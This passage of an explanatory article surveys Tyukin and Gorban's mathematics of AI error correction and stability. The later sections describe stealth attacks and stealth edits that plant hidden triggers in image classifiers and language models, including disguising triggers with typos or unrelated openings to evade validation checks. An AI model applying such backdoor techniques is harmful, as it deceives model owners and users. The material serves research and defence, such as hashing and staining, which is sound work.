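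*Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) accepts that the dimension of data can be far below the number of features, and argues that the right way to measure it depends on the task. For error correction, the measure should reflect how well points can be separated. This is sensible, but it makes the theorem less useful for prediction, since we may have to try separating the data to learn their dimension.

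### Removing false pedestrians

The 2016 team tested correctors on a real network. They trained VGG-11, a standard image-recognition design, to detect pedestrians, using 114,000 images with a pedestrian and 375,000 without. When the network detected a pedestrian, the corrector used 4,096 features from one of the network's last layers and could reject the detection. It could not recover pedestrians that the network had missed.

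Two standard rules for estimating how many of the 4,096 dimensions mattered gave 13 and 45, and what the theory guarantees depends on which estimate we use. For 114,000 correct cases, the simple bound M/2ⁿ is about 14 in 13 dimensions, which guarantees nothing, and about three in a billion in 45 dimensions.

The results were closer to the optimistic answer. After the team reduced the data to 50 dimensions and rescaled them, a single neuron could remove any one of 25 randomly chosen false alarms without rejecting any of the 114,000 pedestrians. The rescaling was essential, because a cruder corrector without it wrongly rejected about 2% of the pedestrians, some 2,400 images, to remove one false alarm. A single neuron could also remove all 25 false alarms together, but this required more than 87 dimensions.

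Those tests reused the network's training images of pedestrians. The team also tried three street videos the network had not seen, with a new corrector for each. For the two videos below, they found the boundary with a support vector machine, a slower method that improves its answer over many rounds.

| Video | False alarms before | False alarms after | Correct detections before | Correct detections after |
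|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, 288 frames | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH Zürich, 1,208 frames | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

The first result is excellent, but the second is a poor trade-off for most purposes. The corrector removed nine false alarms but also discarded 118 correct detections, and in a car, missing a pedestrian is usually worse than a false alarm.

Since the team made a separate corrector for each video, the zeros are mainly evidence that the errors were separable, and much weaker evidence of how well a corrector would handle new errors. The third video, which the team filmed in Nottingham, provides some evidence on new errors. A Fisher corrector built from a few of the video's 189 false alarms removed considerably more false alarms than those few. But it rejected more real pedestrians as the number of errors it had to handle grew. The support vector machine removed 13 false alarms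 in this video without rejecting any real pedestrians, and its performance declined more slowly, but it was worse at catching errors it had not been trained on.

The theory suggests adding a second neuron. If the first boundary leaves fewer than n correct cases on the wrong side, a second boundary at right angles to it can normally separate them from the error. Gorban and Tyukin calculated that in a uniform 100-dimensional ball this would work for 70 million billion points, with a chance of failure below one in a hundred million. The 2016 experiments did not include a second neuron.

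### Families of errors and few-shot learning

Building a corrector from one example is one-shot learning, which means learning a class from a single labelled example. Here the class is "errors like this one". Few-shot learning uses a handful of examples. Both often work surprisingly well with networks that have already been trained at length on something else. Gorban and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of the feature space that the long training produces. In that space, they argue, even very simple rules can separate a new class, either because a few features are enough or because there are so many dimensions.

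The 2021 paper also dropped the assumption that data are smoothly spread. It argued that the world consists of things, so data should form dense clusters, one for each kind of thing or situation. It replaced each point with a small ball of radius R and proved that a boundary can separate whole balls. A corrector using such a boundary would catch every error within distance R of the recorded one.

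In 100 dimensions, with α = r = 0.9 and C = 1, the theorem guarantees 99% success against about 9 × 10¹⁸ single points, but only about 92,000 balls of radius 0.1. That may still be enough if each ball represents a whole kind of situation. Whether the next error will fall within the ball is an empirical question that no separation theorem can settle.

For systems with many kinds of error, Gorban, Tyukin and their colleagues proposed a "multi-corrector". It sorts known errors into clusters, gives each cluster its own small corrector, and uses a dispatcher to send each new case to the most suitable one. They tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, both to correct a network's errors and to teach it new classes.

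In *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024) addressed false alarms more directly. Their corrector approves or rejects each decision of a classifier, and they bound both the probability that it rejects a correct decision and the probability that it approves a wrong one. These bounds don't depend on the high-dimensional geometry that first made correctors look promising. They still require new cases to resemble the old ones statistically, an assumption the 2021 paper had warned against relying on in real life.

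Tyukin and Gorban have continued to work together since Tyukin's move to Moscow. *Alexander N. Gorban*, a bibliography of Gorban's work, includes two papers from 2025 that they wrote with others. One is about marking and locking vision models without retraining, part of their research on altering a model from inside. The other, *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, returns to the underlying geometry. It is about when fractional distances in high dimension bunch around a typical value, as ordinary distances tend to do. An ordinary distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. A fractional distance uses a power p between 0 and 1 in place of the square.

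### Could the same geometry explain single brain cells?

Some cells in the human brain respond to one person or object and almost nothing else. Neuroscientists call them concept cells, or "grandmother cells". It is puzzling that a single cell can be so selective, and that it can become so after very few experiences.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (2018), Gorban, Tyukin and Valeriy Makarov proposed that separation theorems could explain both. In the usual simplified model, a nerve cell multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A corrector does the same calculation. If a stimulus arrives as a high-dimensional vector x, a cell whose weights match x will respond to x and ignore nearly everything else. One exposure could be enough to set the weights, because they just copy the stimulus.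 By the simplest bound, a cell with 30 independent inputs could pick out one random stimulus from a million others with 99.9% probability.

The argument shows that a cell can be this selective without an elaborate circuit, but it is much weaker as evidence about what brains do. It assumes that the signals reaching the cell are well spread out over many dimensions, whereas real signals are correlated, like the 4,096 features of the pedestrian detector. Concept cells also respond to different pictures of the same person. The geometry explains why a cell does not respond to other people, but something else has to bring the signals from different pictures of one person close together.

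In the 2016 paper, Gorban, Tyukin and their co-authors speculated that the main job of a large learning system, biological or technical, could be to turn its raw input into a nearly random, high-dimensional form that small groups of neurons can then handle easily. Most of the difficulty would then lie in this conversion, which the separation theorems do not describe.

*Physics of Life Reviews* published the paper with comments by other scientists. One was by the Czech mathematician Věra Kůrková, who had done some of the groundwork for the theory. In 1993 she and Paul Kainen introduced almost orthogonal bases, which are sets of directions nearly at right angles to each other. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many such directions, and a cell tuned to one barely reacts to the others. In *Some insights from high-dimensional spheres*, Kůrková (2019) traces the paper's title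 to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Eugene Wigner on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in natural science.

In their 2019 reply, Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin recognised that one of the main themes of the discussion was the difference between the theory's random distributions and the far less random ones in nature, but they kept to the general idea. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov Slizneva and Tyukin, 2020) discusses this "blessing of dimensionality" alongside the better-known "curse", which makes many problems exponentially harder as dimensions are added.

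## AI instability and stealth attacks, with Desmond Higham

The geometry that lets an engineer correct a single AI error would also help an attacker plant one. Tyukin and Gorban studied this possibility with Desmond Higham, a numerical analyst at the University of Edinburgh. Numerical analysts study how reliably computers carry out approximate calculations. One of their oldest concerns is stability, which is whether a small error in the data causes a small or a large error in the result, and the same concern applies to classifiers.

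In *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), Tyukin, Higham and Gorban treated two kinds of attack in one mathematical framework. They wrote the paper for that year's International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, and the three were still publishing together in 2024. Alexander Bastounis, who was at Edinburgh with Higham and later at Leicester and King's, joined them in 2021.

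### Changing the input or changing the system

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. For instance, a little graffiti can make a system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, and whoever adds it needs no access to the system. A stealth attack, a term the 2020 paper introduced, is a small malicious change to the AI system itself. It alters the response to one chosen input, the trigger, and leaves the system's test results almost unchanged. A stealth attack requires the ability to edit the system, and Tyukin and colleagues had in mind a corrupt or disgruntled member of a large software team.

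Their theorem on adversarial examples relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. Suppose the feature vectors of one class fill a ball of radius r evenly, and the classifier gives a different answer just outside it. In n dimensions, the inner ball of radius r − ε contains a fraction (1 − ε/r)ⁿ of the volume, and every vector outside that inner ball is within ε of the surface. If ε is 5% of r, the inner ball contains 60% of the volume in 10 dimensions but only 0.6% in 100. So in 100 dimensions, a small change to the feature vector can change the answer for at least 99.4% of the class.

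The full theorem allows the density to be up to C times the uniform density, the same kind of condition that made errors easy to correct. Features that are well spread in many dimensions therefore make a classifier easier both to fix and to fool. The three authors concluded that a classifier can resist adversarial examples only if its data are tightly concentrated or its dimension is low. This follows only if the boundary between classes lies close around the ball. A classifier could also resist them by keeping its boundary far from the data, and the theorem does not estimate how many real classifiers do.

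Tests with random noise can easily miss this weakness. According to *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023), systems that withstand large random disturbances can still fail under tiny, carefully chosen ones. In many dimensions, a random disturbance is almost at right angles to the direction that leads to the boundary. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a random disturbance typically moves it only about 1/55 of the disturbance's length towards a flat boundary. Noise ten times as strong as the smallest successful attack would then change the answer less than once in ten million tries.

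### What is inevitable about stealth attacks

To check for tampering, the owner of an AI system might keep a secret validation set, a list of inputs with the system's normal answers. The attacker knows only an upper limit M on its length. The altered system has to give the same answers as before on the whole list but a different answer on the trigger.

One extra neuron can do this if it responds to the trigger and to nothing on the list. This is the separation problem from error correction, with the trigger in place of the error. For a trigger drawn at random from a ball, the 2020 paper shows that the probability of success is at least 1 − M/(2γ)ⁿ, where M is the number of cases on the list, n is the dimension, and γ is a number below 1 that leaves a margin around the trigger. With 1,000 cases in 10 dimensions, the guaranteed probability is below 3%.

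*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) showed that low dimension gives little protection. Its main theorem assumes that the attacker knows the radius of a ball containing the feature vectors of every validation case and that, for any point on a sphere inside that ball, the attacker can find an input whose feature vector is close to it.

Let the trigger's feature vector point in a random direction and have length δR, with δ at most 1. The extra neuron can respond to a validation case only if the two feature vectors are less than arccos(γδ) apart in angle. If the attacker can place the trigger exactly, then

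P(success) ≥ 1 − Ms,

where s is the share of all directions in n dimensions that lie within that angle of a given one. This share shrinks fast as n grows. With 10,000 validation cases and γδ = 0.9, the guarantee is about 20% in 10 dimensions and 99.99% in 20. But the attacker can also raise γδ. At 0.99, the guarantee is already above 99.99% in 10 dimensions.

High dimension makes the attack easier, but an attacker can get as close to certainty as they like in any dimension, though this requires larger weights and a more exact trigger. In an example with 200 dimensions, 2,500 cases and γδ = 0.3, the guaranteed chance of success is 95.6% if the trigger's feature vector is off by 1% of its length. It drops to 10.5% at 5%, and there is no guarantee at 10%. A further theorem, which assumes that the validation cases are also random and well spread, still guarantees 88.6% at 10%.

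"Inevitability" therefore means that an attacker who can edit the system and place the trigger precisely enough will almost certainly get past any fixed secret list. It doesn't mean that anyone will gain such access or that every network allows such precise triggers. The owner could also still detect the change by other means, such as comparing the weights with a saved copy.

The team tested the attack on two standard image collections. For CIFAR-10, they added a neuron to a network with 87.56% accuracy and checked it against 1,000 images. Of 20 attacks, 13 succeeded, although with so few trials the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The network had 128 features, but only about nine were active for a typical image. The theorem gives no guarantee in nine dimensions at the settings they used, so the attacks did better than the theory guaranteed.

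For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all 20 attacks succeeded when the team added a neuron, and 17 of 20 when they overwrote an existing one. When they reduced the dimension of the features, these numbers fell to 10 and 8. Doubling δ brought them back to 20 and 17, which fits the theorem. In 14 of 20 cases, the original network still assigned the trigger to the right digit, so the error came from the change to the network and the trigger was not an adversarial example.

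The attack requires access to the model, which is a strong assumption, and someone who can edit a system has simpler ways to damage it. Tyukin and colleagues reply that such access is common, because companies outsource training and developers build on models downloaded from public repositories. Their attack would also go undetected by the check an owner is most likely to run. As defences, they suggest narrower layers, removing redundant neurons, making precise triggers harder to find, and hashing, which means computing a short code from the model that changes if anyone alters the model. Hashing is the simplest, but it doesn't help an owner who never had a clean copy.

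### Why good accuracy cannot certify stability

Networks can also be unstable without any attacker. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) examined whether good results on test data can rule out such instability. Its eight authors included Tyukin, Higham and Prokhorov, Tyukin's co-author since his control theory days.

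Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions, as a square whose four corners lie on a circle. The corners are the class 1 data, and the class 0 data lie on the arcs between them, some distance from the corners. One network assigns class 1 to everything in the square and class 0 to everything outside it. It classifies all the data correctly, but a random nudge to a corner point leaves that point inside the square only a quarter of the time. In n dimensions the square becomes a cube and this chance falls to 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for n = 20.

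A second network with the same architecture uses a slightly larger square, and small nudges to the data don't change its answers. Neither network makes any errors on the training or test data, however much data there is, so an algorithm that selects networks only by their errors can't distinguish the stable one from the unstable one. The two can even have identical weights and differ by as little as we like in their biases, the constants added inside each neuron.

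The theorem covers an infinite family of data distributions and networks with two or more layers, though not networks with the classical sigmoid neuron. Half the data belong to class 1 on average, so a sample of 10,000 points has a 99.97% probability of containing at least 4,800 unstable points.

A common remedy is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) describe this approach in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*, alongside Lyapunov stability, the idea Tyukin started from. But Bastounis and colleagues found that limiting the constant doesn't always work. The last step of their unstable network turns a number into a class. Up to that step, the constant can be as small as we like, but the answer still jumps because the number is exactly on the threshold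 between classes. The remedy works if the number is far enough from the threshold.

An engineer could easily find this network's weakness, since almost any small random disturbance changes its answers for class 1. Bastounis and colleagues accept that training on disturbed data might solve the problem, but they point out that checking every small disturbance can be overwhelming in high dimension. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* explains that random noise may no longer reveal the weakness if there is even a small gap between the data and the boundary.

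The stable network isn't safe on all data either. Suppose that one of the corner points lies a little further out, on a corner of the larger cube. In 30 dimensions this point comes up about once in 2.1 billion draws, so a million tests would have a 99.95% chance of missing it. A million tests without a failure would give us 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, which is good enough for many purposes, but not if an attacker is looking for the bad point.

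A more basic objection is that the authors built these data for the purpose, and real images presumably don't sit on the corners of cubes. The theorem proves that many bad cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice. It applies to "distribution-agnostic" learning, where the theory must work for data of any distribution, and may not apply when the data have a known structure. The authors largely accept this in their conclusion, where they call for "more appropriate models of reality" in learning theory and for methods that keep correcting AI systems in use.

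Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, who are outside the group, cite this work and prove related limits in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024). They show that when inputs are real numbers of unlimited precision, no algorithm can solve most classification problems exactly, or reliably recognise its own failures. When the inputs are rounded and bounded, the problem becomes solvable in principle, because a computer could store every answer in a table. For small colour images with 256 levels per number, that table would need about 10⁷³⁹⁸ entries. This more hopeful result doesn't remove the earlier limit from Bastounis and colleagues, which concerns what a sample of data can reveal rather than what an algorithm can compute.

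### One kind of edit for repair and misuse

*Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, brought correctors and stealth attacks together. Its co-authors included Tyukin, Higham, Gorban and Bastounis. A stealth edit changes a few of a language model's weights so that the model gives a chosen response to one prompt. The model's owner can use such an edit to correct a hallucination, which is a false or nonsensical answer, but someone else can make one secretly as an attack.

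The same quantity determines how precise the edit is in both cases. Suppose that a random prompt sets off the edit by accident with probability p. Two independent prompts then both set it off with probability p². For that to happen, both feature vectors must be very close to the trigger's, and therefore close to each other. If q is the probability that two random prompts are that close, p² can't exceed q, so

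p ≤ √q.

If one pair of prompts in a million is that close, the edit misfires on at most one prompt in a thousand. Sutton and colleagues convert q into an "intrinsic dimension", −1 − log₂ q, calibrated so that data spread evenly through an n-dimensional ball have dimension n. In the models they studied, the intrinsic dimension was typically much lower than the number of features. A higher intrinsic dimension makes a model easier to repair without side effects but also makes an attack harder to notice.

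They tested Llama 3 8b, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4b, small models that newer ones have long since overtaken. They took 1,000 edits from each of two collections of factual prompts and made them one at a time. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt triggered an edit. They also designed an add-on block, the "jet-pack", to hold thousands of corrections at once, and tested it with up to 4,000. Other prompts rarely triggered these corrections either, although edits interfered with one another more often in Mamba's early layers. The team counted any answer that differed from the one in the collection as a hallucination, whether or not it was false, so the tests measured how well the edits controlled the models' answers rather than whether they made them more truthful.

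Each edit targets a single prompt. This precision has benefits for repair, but a user who rewords the question may well get the old mistake again. It suits an attacker much better, since nobody is likely to test the exact wording of the trigger, especially if it contains typing errors or follows an unrelated sentence. The team tested both disguises, using 500 prompts from each collection for the typing errors and 300 for each kind of unrelated opening, and found little effect on the models' other responses.

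The assumption about access is also easier to accept for language models than for the image classifiers, because many people download language models that strangers have modified and the attacker doesn't need the training data. Sutton and colleagues warn that an attack could be catastrophic if the model can run code or write to a database, and that the model's owner might mistake the attack for an ordinary hallucination.

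### Marking and locking a model

In 2025, part of the group used the technique to protect a model's owner. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed how an owner could mark a model to recognise a stolen copy, or make the model nearly useless to a thief. Tyukin and Gorban were co-authors, but Higham was not. Two of the co-authors worked at Synoptix, an ARaISE project partner.

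A "stain" is a detector with randomly chosen weights that responds strongly only to a secret image. A "lock" adds a second component that spoils the model's output until the detector detects a small secret patch in the corner of the picture. The owner can add either one by changing a few weights directly, with no training data, whereas earlier methods required training or retraining the model.

The owner can also calculate a limit on how often ordinary images will set off the detector. One bound uses the geometry of the features. In d dimensions, for large d, it is approximately

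V/(d(Δ − m)²),

where V is the total variance of the features, m is the length of their average, and Δ is the response that counts as a detection. The other bound uses only a count of false alarms in a sample, with an allowance for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. If there are no false alarms among 2,000 independent inputs, this bound is about 4.3%, and with a million inputs it falls to about 0.23%. These are worst-case limits, and the results were better. Sutton and colleagues stained four widely used vision models dozens of times in each of several layers, and no ordinary image produced a stronger response than the secret one.

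The locks also worked well. Unlocked models performed close to the originals, with some loss in one object detector. However, stains have a weakness as evidence of ownership. Anyone with a copy of a model can now easily add a stain, so a thief could add one and claim the model. The paper acknowledges this "forging" problem, which earlier methods largely avoided because owners had to add their stains during training. An owner would presumably also need dated evidence of which stain came first.

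### Tyukin's public statements on AI errors

In the ARaISE findings on UKRI's website, Tyukin lists stealth attacks and new criteria for detecting instability among the main results. He also reports that accuracy alone can fail to distinguish stable systems from unstable ones, and acknowledges that "further work is needed to bridge the gap" between theory and practice. In 2022 the fellowship released software for building error correctors and software for analysing a network's vulnerability to stealth attacks. Several other projects had used the corrector software, but its exact impact was not yet known.

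Tyukin put the case more strongly in his lectures. In *The challenge of AI errors* (Tyukin, 2023), the abstract of a seminar he gave in Cambridge that March, he asked whether anyone can compute a model that is both accurate and verifiably stable. He proposed accepting that errors are inevitable and correcting them "on-the-job", with guarantees and without retraining. He gave talks on similar themes in Newcastle and Eindhoven that year. In *The inevitability and typicality of instabilities and fragility in AI*, a 2024 talk at the International Centre for Mathematical Sciences in Edinburgh, he said that extreme sensitivity to small changes is "not just possible, but even expected".

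"Inevitable" and "typical" are fair descriptions of the theorems' results when their conditions hold. They are less well supported as descriptions of AI in general, because the theorems don't establish how often real systems meet those conditions. The case for correcting errors in use rests only on the fact that deployed systems make mistakes.

In these statements, Tyukin is concerned with systems that fail or that someone has tampered with. Neither the ARaISE record nor the lecture abstracts mention human extinction or a pause in AI development. He comes closest to a position on regulation in the fellowship's abstract, where he warns that "unregulated application of uncertified data-driven AI" brings huge risks. This suggests he favours some form of oversight and certification, but he doesn't propose a specific rule there or name a body to enforce one.
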